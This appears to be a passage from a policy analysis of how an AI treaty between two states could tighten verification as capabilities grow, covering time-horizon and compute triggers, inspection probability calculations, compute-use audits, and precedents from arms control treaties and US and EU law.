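A treaty could also tighten inspections whenever AI progress runs at, say, twice its earlier rate. This responds directly to the faster progress that makes a fixed trigger level too high. However, one strong model doesn't establish a new rate, so the panel has to wait for several.

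Ho and colleagues tested how long it might take to detect an acceleration in AI progress. They simulated test scores in which capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast, fitted a line with one bend to the results and compared the slopes on either side. With moderate noise, and with every model following the faster trend, they detected the change within two to three months. With noisier data, detection took up to about four times as long. When they simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, in combination with other evidence.

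The wait was longer at Anthropic, where progress sped up from about October 2025. Mowshowitz recounts that the company's documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that a later document for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 came out in November 2026, thirteen months after the change began, though METR had started work only in August. If confirming an acceleration under a treaty took thirteen months and mobilising took nine more, an indicator that doubles every two months would double eleven times before tier 2 was working.

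A rate trigger therefore seems better suited to starting preparations, or to lowering *L*, than to replacing a level. A 38% false-alarm rate is tolerable if the alarm only leads the states to hire inspectors sooner.

### Preparing the next tier in advance

The formula depends only on the ratio of *m* + *s* to *d*, so halving the lead time exactly offsets a doubling of the pace. If the states cut *s* from nine months to three by preparing tier 2 in advance, a trigger at *D*/8 is early enough even when *d* = 2. At the old pace, they could instead raise the trigger to about a third of *D* and stay in the lighter tier for longer.

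Measurement can be quicker too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts a typical evaluation at one to two weeks or more, so much of a three-month *m* would go to arranging access and settling disputes. METR doesn't promise to test every model, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time-horizon figure. A treaty would have to require its panel to test every model.

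The states could also use two triggers, one for preparation and one for inspections. Suppose preparation takes eight months, and switching to the stricter inspections takes one more. With *d* = 4 and *m* = 3, the schedule would run like this:

| Month | Indicator | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *D*/8 | A model crosses the preparation trigger |
| 3 | | The panel certifies the crossing, and hiring and installation begin |
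| 8 | *D*/2 | A model crosses the inspection trigger |
| 11 | | The panel certifies it, and preparation is complete |
| 12 | *D* | Tier 2 inspections begin |

Inspectors arrive at least as early as they would under a single trigger at *D*/8, but the states don't commit to admitting them until AI has reached half the danger level. If progress stalls before then, the states have spent money but haven't exposed anything.

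Preparation for some equipment has to begin when the states sign. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers would probably need less than two years to design and test one version of a secure processor that oversees an AI chip. Engineers would then retrofit it to existing chips. With *s* = 24 and *m* = 3, the indicator doubles 6.75 times, so the trigger should be set at about *D*/108. If *D* is 160 hours, the trigger is about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 model reached in April 2025.

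### Why a fixed compute line loosens

A trigger level in FLOP becomes less strict as training methods improve, even if nobody amends it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a trigger level of *C* must fall to *C*/*g*ⁿ after *n* years to stay equally strict.

The earlier calculation for hidden clusters used *g* = 3, but estimates of *g* vary widely. Ho and colleagues measured how much extra compute improves capability within families of models that share a training recipe, then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods and data. Their central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, but they had usable data on only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the range is 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 once it includes the later stages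 of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly developers reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. It gives a factor of 16 or 60 for 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20 for the following year. Catch-up progress is close to what a compute line has to guard against, since a cheat may be copying a capability that a rival is known to have. At the low end, Epoch AI reports that the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply a factor of 2.23 for runs of about 10²³ FLOP.

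Applied to the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft treaty bans training, these estimates give:

| Source | Yearly factor | Line after one year | Line after two years | Line halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23 | 4.5 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ | 10.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10²³ | 10²² | 3.6 months |
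| MIRI | 20 | 5 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.8 months |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the ban threshold would have to fall to 10²² FLOP within two years. The draft now requires no oversight below that level.

A low trigger level may loosen more slowly than a high one, because gains in algorithmic efficiency may be smaller at low compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more at larger scales: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI notes that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. It also warns that the paper extrapolates from experiments at or below 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger.

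A state that already owns a strong model can use it to provide better training data for a new one, which then needs less compute to train. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A state that wanted to cheat could use this technique to stay below almost any trigger level based on training compute.

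Because *g* is so uncertain, fixing a rate of decline at signing would probably be a mistake. Each year, the panel could instead test models trained just below the line and lower the line until models just below it score no better than such models did when the treaty began.

A compute trigger also needs lead time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. With a twelve-month lead, that growth alone would put the trigger at a fifth of the danger level. But if efficiency also improves sixfold that year, the danger level itself falls to a sixth, so the trigger should be set at one thirtieth of today's danger level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the algorithms for running finished models become about three times as efficient each year, so a trigger based on a state's total stock of chips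 loosens too.

### Two triggers on the record of 2023 to 2026

The following illustration applies two invented triggers to the published record. It allows nine months for mobilisation after each figure came out and treats an eight-hour time horizon as the danger level, though nobody has shown that eight hours is dangerous.

The first candidate is a time horizon. A panel could not have used it in 2023 or 2024, because METR published its first horizons in March 2025. At that point, drafters could have defended two values of *d*. The long-run doubling time was about seven months, according to a review of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, but the paper also found signs that it had dropped to four months in 2024. With a planned lead of twelve months, *d* = 7 puts the trigger at 2 hours 26 minutes and *d* = 4 puts it at one hour.

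Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 50 minutes, fell just short of the one-hour trigger. METR added o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, on April 16, 2025, so tier 2 would have been due in mid-January 2026. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, about five weeks later. The trigger would have been early enough only because METR published promptly. If a panel had taken another three months to certify the result, tier 2 would have come two months too late.

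The higher trigger would have fired too late. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's August figure for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes, nine minutes below the trigger. The trigger would have fired by December 19, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Tier 2 could then have arrived as late as September 2026, seven months after AI passed the danger level.

The second candidate tightens verification when capabilities improve at twice their earlier rate. Ho and colleagues ran their method on real scores and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is 1.95, so a twofold trigger would not have fired. The acceleration was probably real, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The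 trigger would have fired on November 5, 2026, if the panel had accepted METR's overall judgment of "about twice" rather than its main estimate of 1.9.

| Trigger | Fires | Tier 2 due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of 1 hour | April 2025 | January 2026 | Five weeks early |
| Time horizon of 2 hours 26 minutes | By December 2025 | By September 2026 | Up to seven months late |
| Progress at twice the earlier rate | November 2026 | August 2027 | About 18 months late |

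Even at the one-hour trigger, inspectors would have lacked the tools they needed. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could count chips and set up cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought that interviews and whistleblower programmes needed relatively little preparation, but expected that a state could get around monitoring devices, on the chips or beside them, until research had advanced substantially.

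Tier 2 requires the two states to show that inspectors have a 90% chance of recognising a forbidden training run. They could not have shown this in January 2026, although they could have confirmed where the declared chips were and questioned the people who ran them.

The tools had improved somewhat by the time the rate trigger fired. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which the hardware firm Amodo published after the July 2026 open letter on pacing, describes the firm's pilot. The pilot taps the network traffic of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of the work. The startup Lucid Computing was running a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Expanding from single racks to 100 large sites by August 2027 would be very ambitious.

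An earlier trigger could hardly have solved this. If the equipment takes two years and certification another three months, work had to begin in November 2023 to be ready for February 2026, but no time horizons had been published by then to activate the trigger.

### Stepping down

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to about 12. METR added the model to its page on February 20, 2026, and fixed the statistical mistake on March 3. If a treaty had set its trigger level *L* at 13 hours, the first estimate would have triggered tighter verification even though the corrected estimate was below *L*.

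An error of this kind is easy to fix if the panel finds it during mobilisation, because the step can lapse before inspectors have seen anything new. Once tier 2 inspections have begun, relaxing them saves effort, but a rival keeps whatever its inspectors have already learned.

A treaty should also set the level for relaxing verification below the level for tightening it. Otherwise, two readings on either side of *L* could tighten verification one quarter and relax it the next. The measurement uncertainty suggests roughly how large the gap should be. If horizons can be off by a factor of 2.3, a treaty that tightens verification at 20 hours might relax it below about 9 hours.

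A minimum period in each tier prevents the same problem. It should be at least *m* + *s*, because states that dismantle tier 2 will have to wait that long to restore it if they need it again. Keeping the inspectors trained and the equipment in place after a step down would shorten the wait.

The best model's score rarely falls, so a step down is more likely to result from a change in the other numbers. Progress may slow, or new evidence may show that the states set *D* too low. Naam, for instance, argues that tests greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in real research. Suppose the best model is at *D*/20 and the doubling time lengthens from two months to four. The correct trigger rises from *D*/64 to *D*/8, and the relaxing level, which is 2.3 times lower, rises to about *D*/18. The best model is below that level, so the states could return to tier 1 once the minimum period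 was over.

It is disputable whether requirements should be allowed to loosen again after they tighten. Governments will accept a tightening more readily if it can be reversed, especially since false alarms are likely over time. But dangerous models still exist when progress slows, because their owners keep the weights and the training methods. A state that plans to cheat also has a strong reason to press for looser requirements.

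The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could relax its own risk limit if China accelerates. That makes sense for a limit on development, because restraint by only one side puts that side at a disadvantage. The same reasoning doesn't apply to verification, because a state has more reason to inspect a rival that is speeding up.

A reasonable compromise is to tighten requirements automatically but relax them only when both states agree, except when the panel corrects an error. This gives either state a veto over relaxation, which will put off a government that fears false alarms. The treaty could reassure it by requiring the panel to recalculate the trigger every year and publish the result, so that a state using its veto would have to do so despite the panel's figures.

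### False alarms and late triggers

How early to tighten depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, *M* the harm from a late trigger, and *p* the probability that AI will reach the danger level before tier 2 would otherwise be ready. Tightening now is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the states should wait until *p* is 50%. If a late trigger is nine times as harmful, they should act at 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, at 1%.

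The running example gives an idea of *M*. Suppose a round of inspections takes three months and tier 2 arrives six months, or two rounds, late. A cheat whose forbidden run lasts through one round then has a 50% chance of escaping detection, instead of 10%. If the run lasts through both rounds and the rounds are independent, the chance is 25% instead of 1%. How much this matters depends on whether secret progress could be decisive.

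The state with the better methods has more to lose from inspections triggered by false alarms, so it will prefer a higher *L*. Repeated false alarms could also persuade a government to leave the treaty, which would end verification. That is a reason not to set *L* at *D*/64 merely because the pace might double.

A separate preparation trigger lets the states start preparing when *p* is perhaps 5% and wait for stronger evidence before they let more inspectors into the sites.

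## Turning a trigger into more inspection and reporting

In the running example, when the panel certifies a crossing, inspectors must raise their chance of finding a violation from 50% to 90%. The treaty can include this requirement in one line, but someone has to calculate how many visits it takes.

### What each tier costs

Suppose a state has *N* declared sites, *k* of them are in violation, and inspectors visit *n* sites chosen at random. They miss the violation only if every site they choose is one of the *N* − *k* clean ones. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the detection probability is

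*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

With *N* = 100 and *k* = 2, the fraction simplifies to (100 − *n*)(99 − *n*)/9,900. For 30 visits it is 70 × 69/9,900 = 48.8%, so inspectors have a 51.2% chance of choosing at least one guilty site. With 29 visits, the chance would be just under 50%.

To estimate how many inspectors are needed, suppose they complete a round of visits every three months, each visit takes a team of four, and one inspector can make 25 visits a year.

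| Tier | Visits per round | Detection probability | Visits a year in each state | Inspectors for both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 51.2% | 120 | 38 |
| 2 | 69 | 90.6% | 276 | 88 |
| 3 | 90 | 99.1% | 360 | 115 |

Moving from tier 1 to tier 2 adds 39 visits per round, more than the 21 added by moving from tier 2 to tier 3.

These numbers are manageable by the standards of existing inspectorates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly 2.3 per facility. Tier 1 would require 1.2 visits per site, and tier 3 would require 3.6.

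Recruitment would be harder, because the states would be competing with AI companies for staff. The same researchers put inspectors' pay at those two organisations at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At the engineers' rates, 115 inspectors would cost about $58 million to $345 million a year. The states could afford that, since even the higher figure is only about a ninth of the cost of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, at 2025 prices.

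The table also depends on *k*. If better training methods let the forbidden run fit in a single site, the detection probability is *n*/100, and the three goals require 50, 90 and 99 visits. Tier 3's 90 visits would then provide only the 90% detection probability that tier 2 is supposed to guarantee.

### Violations that inspectors fail to recognise

The calculation assumes that inspectors always detect a violation at a site they visit. At a chemical plant, a sample can often show whether there is one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors at AI sites therefore have to judge what a computation is for.

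If inspectors recognise a violation only some of the time, and each guilty site they visit gives them a separate chance, the detection probabilities fall as follows:

| Chance of recognising a violation on site | 30 visits | 69 visits | 90 visits | All 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 80% | 42% | 80% | 92% | 96% |
| 50% | 28% | 57% | 70% | 75% |

At 80%, inspectors can still meet the tier 1 goal with 37 visits and the tier 2 goal with 86, but they can't meet the tier 3 goal even by visiting every site. At 50%, they can't meet the tier 2 goal either.

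Even these figures are probably optimistic, because a state would likely use the same disguise at both sites. If a disguise that works at one site works at every site, then with an 80% chance of recognition, the detection probability cannot exceed 80%, however many sites inspectors visit.

More visits also produce more false accusations. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of clean sites, a compliant state has a 26% chance of facing at least one accusation per round in tier 1 and a 60% chance in tier 3. The treaty needs a quick way to clear up such cases, or tightening will make the two states trust each other less.

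### Sites that nobody declared

The calculation also assumes that the violation happens at a declared site. A cheating state can choose whichever kind of site is safer, so the treaty's real detection probability is the lower of the probabilities for declared and hidden sites. If searches have a 40% chance of finding a hidden run, going from tier 1 to tier 3 at declared sites makes no difference to a state that can hide one.

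A state's ability to hide a run depends on the run's size. Intelligence services can probably locate a cluster of 10,000 H100s, and a single hidden cluster just below that size would need about three years to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Two declared sites with 100,000 H100s each would together finish it in about 56 days. To match them, the state would need 20 such hidden clusters and would have to make them work together. If each cluster has only a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that searchers find at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

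A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, however, needs only two hidden clusters, so the chance of finding at least one falls to 19%. Searches therefore have to improve as training becomes more efficient, even if no trigger has fired.

### How many sites and how often

Coverage is the share of sites that inspectors visit in a round, and frequency is the number of rounds in a year. The formula applies only to a single round. If a violation continues and inspectors draw a new random sample each time, inspectors at tier 1 coverage have a 51% chance of finding it after one round, 76% after two and 94% after four.

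A short run can fall between rounds, though. Suppose each round takes place on a single day, once a quarter, and inspectors can recognise a run only while it is in progress. Even tier 3 coverage would then find a 56-day run that starts at a random time only about 61% of the time, because that is the chance that the run overlaps with a round. A state that knows the dates can schedule the run between rounds.

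Inspectors who visited only 30 sites, but every 28 days, would get two chances during the run and find it 76% of the time. They would make 390 visits a year instead of 360. For short runs, then, tripling the frequency of visits to 30 sites achieves more than raising coverage from 30 sites to 90.

Good records make frequent inspections less important. If inspectors can trust a site's logs, a visit in December can expose a run that ended in October. The visit would come too late to prevent the run, but the state would have to expect the run to be discovered.

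### What else a step can tighten

A step can lower the level above which states must report a training run. The obvious way to avoid reporting is to split a large run into parts that each stay below that level. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist examine how cloud providers could detect such splitting and are fairly optimistic. The treaty can also require states to add related runs together.

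States can report their compute use in more detail at each tier. In tier 1, a state might report how many chips each site holds and how many hours they ran. In tier 2, it could break those hours down into training, research and serving customers, and in tier 3, it could provide a log of every large job. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify then or soon afterwards.

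Continuous monitoring has a larger effect on the calculation. With a device at every site all year, no site or period goes unmonitored, so the detection probability depends only on whether the device, or the person reading its data, recognises a violation. People can also monitor a site continuously. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, an arrangement that lasted thirteen years. At that rate, a state with 100 sites would need 3,000 resident inspectors, so they make sense only at a few of the largest sites.

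Interviews can extend from site managers to the engineers who start the jobs. They reveal less than reading code does, and an engineer may know about computing sites that the state never declared. Searches for undeclared sites can start with satellite images and chip sales records and expand to visits to suspicious buildings, but they need to be thorough even in tier 1.

Some of these measures could start immediately, while others are still experimental:

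| Measure | How it tightens | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | More sites, more often | Ready |
| Reporting thresholds | States report smaller runs | Ready, though inspectors need a way to spot divided runs |
| Accounts of compute use | Job logs replace totals | Companies could start now; audits that a state cannot fool are unproven |
| Interviews | Engineers as well as managers | Ready, with little preparation |
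| Network monitoring and recomputing samples of work | More racks, then whole sites | Pilots, such as Amodo's on a single rack |
| Searches for undeclared sites | Smaller clusters | Workable for large data centres, weak for small clusters |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, and suggests that inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and audit whether they serve research into more capable AI. This order is sensible, and the audits could begin soon wherever the operator's list of jobs is honest, but a state hiding a forbidden run would falsify the list.

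The measures that are ready mostly increase coverage and frequency, while the tools for recognising a disguised run are still being piloted. If the two states moved to tier 2 now, they could probably send inspectors to 69 sites. But if the inspectors recognised only half the violations they saw, the detection probability would be 57%, barely above the goal for tier 1.

### Auditing reports of compute use

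In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how AI companies could account for their compute. Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type and the person or account responsible. Logs of research jobs would also include the code, the data and a link to any AI agent that started the job. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how much compute sat idle, and classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable.

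About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of compute in each category, and an outside auditor would check it. In Dean and Larsen's two illustrative disclosures, capabilities research gets 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it.

The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not advance capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each uses. This makes large disguised jobs hard to hide. A job that uses a share *s* of the compute across all such projects has a chance of about 1 − (1 − *s*)³⁰ of appearing among the 30. The chance is 96% for a job with 10% of the compute and 45% for a job with 2%. Visits to randomly chosen sites lack this advantage, because a site with a huge job is no more likely to be chosen than any other.

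Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is an estimate of what auditing could achieve, not a result from a working audit.

If the 6% refers to a share of total compute, it is good enough for some purposes. A company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. But in the running example, 6% of a state's compute equals six sites, and a serious violation needs only two. Six sites could finish the 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 19 days. Audited disclosures would help enforce a limit on overall compute use, but inspectors would still need other methods to find a single forbidden run.

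Two of the attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most are using outside compute that is missing from the log and mislabelling capabilities research as something else. These closely match the two ways the inspection formula's assumptions fail, through undeclared sites and unrecognised violations. Dean and Larsen warn that either attack can happen without anyone at the company intending to deceive.

They also want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry legal penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures. Chief executives and boards would have a strong reason to check the figures themselves. This works when a government is regulating a company. Under a treaty between states, however, the government might have ordered the forbidden run itself, and it would then be unlikely to prosecute anyone for hiding it.

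### Treaties in which scrutiny rises with danger

Several arms control agreements permit or require more scrutiny as the quantity or danger of the controlled item rises, so the parties don't have to renegotiate each time a plant or a weapons test crosses a threshold.

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for inspection agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, caps routine inspections at each facility. It measures nuclear material in effective kilograms, a unit that counts plutonium at its full weight and discounts less enriched uranium. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, paragraph 80 sets the cap at 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is the greater of the facility's stock and its yearly throughput.

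The ceiling is 600 inspector-days with 400 effective kilograms and 1,200 with 1,600, so quadrupling the material doubles the ceiling. The ceiling for such a facility is never below one and a half inspector-years. Reactors and sealed stores, where material is harder to remove unnoticed, each have a ceiling of one-sixth of an inspector-year, regardless of how much they hold.

These are limits on the inspectors, who must make no more visits than they need. They base the number partly on how well the state keeps its own accounts, which gives states a reason to keep good accounts.

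A formula like this could replace the tiers of an AI treaty. If the ceiling on inspection at each site rose with the square root of its effective compute, and effective compute grew ninefold in a year, the ceiling would triple. States would have no trigger level to dispute, but they would still have to agree on how to measure effective compute. The drawback is that inspection would grow more slowly than effective compute, so after that year each unit would get a third as much scrutiny as before.

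The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) between the United States and the Soviet Union limited them to 150 kilotons. It entered into force only in December 1990, with a new protocol on verification. The protocol gave each side the right to inspect the other's test site when the planned yield was above 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, each side could measure the other's explosion, either from the shock wave at the site or with seismic instruments. These thresholds are about a quarter and a third of the treaty's limit.

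Two further details of the protocol would suit an AI treaty. If a state raised a test's planned yield from 50 kilotons or less to more than 50, the other state could reconsider whether to verify the test. If that state chose to verify, the test could not take place until at least 180 days after the new notice. The delay gave inspectors time to prepare before the test, whereas in the running example AI development continues while they prepare.

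The protocol also let inspectors practise regularly. In each of the first five years, if a state held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, its rival could still measure the shock wave at two of that year's largest tests. A treaty could similarly let inspectors practise tier 2 methods at a couple of sites each year during tier 1, which would shorten the mobilisation time.

The weakness was that the testing state itself declared the planned yield. It could avoid the on-site checks by understating the yield, at least until the other side's seismic stations detected the explosion. No comparable instrument detects a training run from abroad.

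The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules by the danger they pose. Part VII of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers Schedule 2, and Part VIII covers Schedule 3, which lists less dangerous chemicals that industry uses in large amounts.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants declare amounts above | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes |
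| Inspections possible above | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Notice before a visit | At least 48 hours | At least 120 hours |
| Longest visit, unless extended | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Routine inspections per site | At most two a year | At most two a year |
| Routine inspections per state | No separate cap | 3 plus 5% of declared sites, or 20 if that is lower |

For the more dangerous schedule, inspectors cover smaller plants, give less warning, and stay longer. They also decide how often to visit Schedule 2 sites based on risk, considering how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores, and how easily it could switch to making weapons.

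NACWC's *Thresholds*, a guide from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, notes that the inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. An AI treaty could use the same gap. If tier 1 required states to declare runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and allowed inspection of runs above 10²⁶, tier 2 could lower both thresholds by a factor of ten. When inspectors gained the right to inspect runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, they would already have a declaration for each one.

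The cap on inspections of Schedule 3 sites, which also covers a further class of chemical plants, shows how weak a scaled system can be. A state with 100 declared sites across the two groups receives at most 3 + 5 = 8 routine inspections a year. If two of the sites were in violation, eight inspections would have a 15% chance of finding a violation, even if inspectors recognised every violation at the sites they visited. The limit of two visits per site a year creates another gap, because a plant that has had both can expect no more routine visits until January.

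None of these thresholds adjusts to progress in technology. They tie scrutiny to the amount of plutonium at a plant or the size of a test, which is enough when a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous in one decade as in the next. A threshold in FLOP is less stable because the danger associated with a given amount of computation changes as technology improves.

### Tiers for AI companies in American and European law

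The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put AI developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it plus some of its own:

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
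| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Give a licensed verifier unredacted access for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

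Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one of their colleagues was still pushing for a September committee session on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

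The bill handles mobilisation time well. A developer that newly qualifies for a higher tier generally has 90 days to comply, and the duty to hire a licensed verifier starts no earlier than a year after the government first licenses one that can take on the work. This means developers don't have to pass an assessment that nobody can carry out. But the government might never license a verifier, which would leave the top tier without its main requirement.

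Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A developer that spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, without audits. In a treaty, the developer that most worries the other side may be a secret government project with no revenue.

The bill also requires the regulator to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms and hardware into account, but allows it only to raise them. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations next year. The regulator could not lower the threshold to cover that new model, which an automatic tightening rule would need to do.

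Under the bill, the verifier judges when new capabilities require more reporting. The verifier times its reports according to how the risks evolve, within the six-month limit. If it concludes that new model capabilities invalidate an earlier finding of acceptable risk, it must submit an additional report within seven days. This trigger has no numerical threshold and applies only to the largest companies.

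The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold without revenue tiers. It sets basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold as technology develops, and can place a model in the stricter category on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. These powers make the Act more adaptable than the American bill but less automatic, because an official has to decide.

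### How closely past treaties matched scrutiny to danger

Two studies from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre use its database of arms control agreements to look for patterns across treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose proposal for inspections triggered by anomalies appeared earlier, published one of them in June 2026. They sorted 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 by who does the inspecting.

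In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and relied on institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members relied on institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival state.

That is awkward for the running example, which has only two parties but would benefit greatly from continuous monitoring. A neutral technical body could run the devices, though two-state treaties have rarely used one. They more often protect each side's own surveillance. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such surveillance, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from two-state treaties. The two states in the example could copy these clauses to protect satellite searches for undeclared sites.

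In *Trust but Quantify* (September), Wan, Miars and colleagues used 31 agreements to examine whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification, which the June study did not test. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 based on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether inspections start automatically, how many phases of a weapon's life they cover, whether the inspectors are independent, and whether the treaty provides for each state's own surveillance. The first four count more than the last two.

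Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones. But the exceptions are large:

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet strategic nuclear arms) | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
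| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons but scores about a third as high as START I, because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. Open Skies scores above the average for high-risk treaties. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict verification because each had the same incentive and ability to demand it from the other.

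The result is suggestive at best. The researchers chose the weights, and the rankings shift when users change them in the online tool. Thirty-one treaties is also a small sample for separating the effect of danger from the effect of having only two parties, since the three highest-scoring treaties were all between Washington and Moscow. And the study compares treaties with one another, so it cannot show whether states accept stricter checks within a treaty as the danger grows, which an automatic tightening rule would require them to do.

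Wan and colleagues think the most feasible way to increase scrutiny of AI as capability rises is to add mechanisms, such as reporting duties and triggers for compliance checks. They expect states to resist deeper access to systems and training data. This is a political judgment that the published averages can't confirm, because they combine the number of mechanisms and the depth of access into one score. Wan and colleagues also conclude that verification matched to risk works best when it prioritises deep access and automatic inspections. If they are right on both points, states will agree most easily to extra visits and reports, but the chance of recognising a violation will stay low because it depends on access.

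Symmetry may be just as hard to achieve. If one of the two states had only 20 sites and a violation still involved two of them, inspectors could reach the 90% goal there with 14 visits per round, compared with 69 in the state with more sites. That state would have to admit inspectors almost five times as often to give its rival the same assurance.

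## Making the step take effect without a new negotiation

In the running example, tier 2 more than doubles the number of visits to each state's sites. If the treaty says only that the states will agree on stricter inspections once AI crosses the trigger level, the state with more to hide can refuse or demand something in return. It will usually have more to hide than when it signed, because the leading models and methods will have become more valuable by then. Until they agree, its rival has a 50% chance of finding a violation instead of the 90% it expected.

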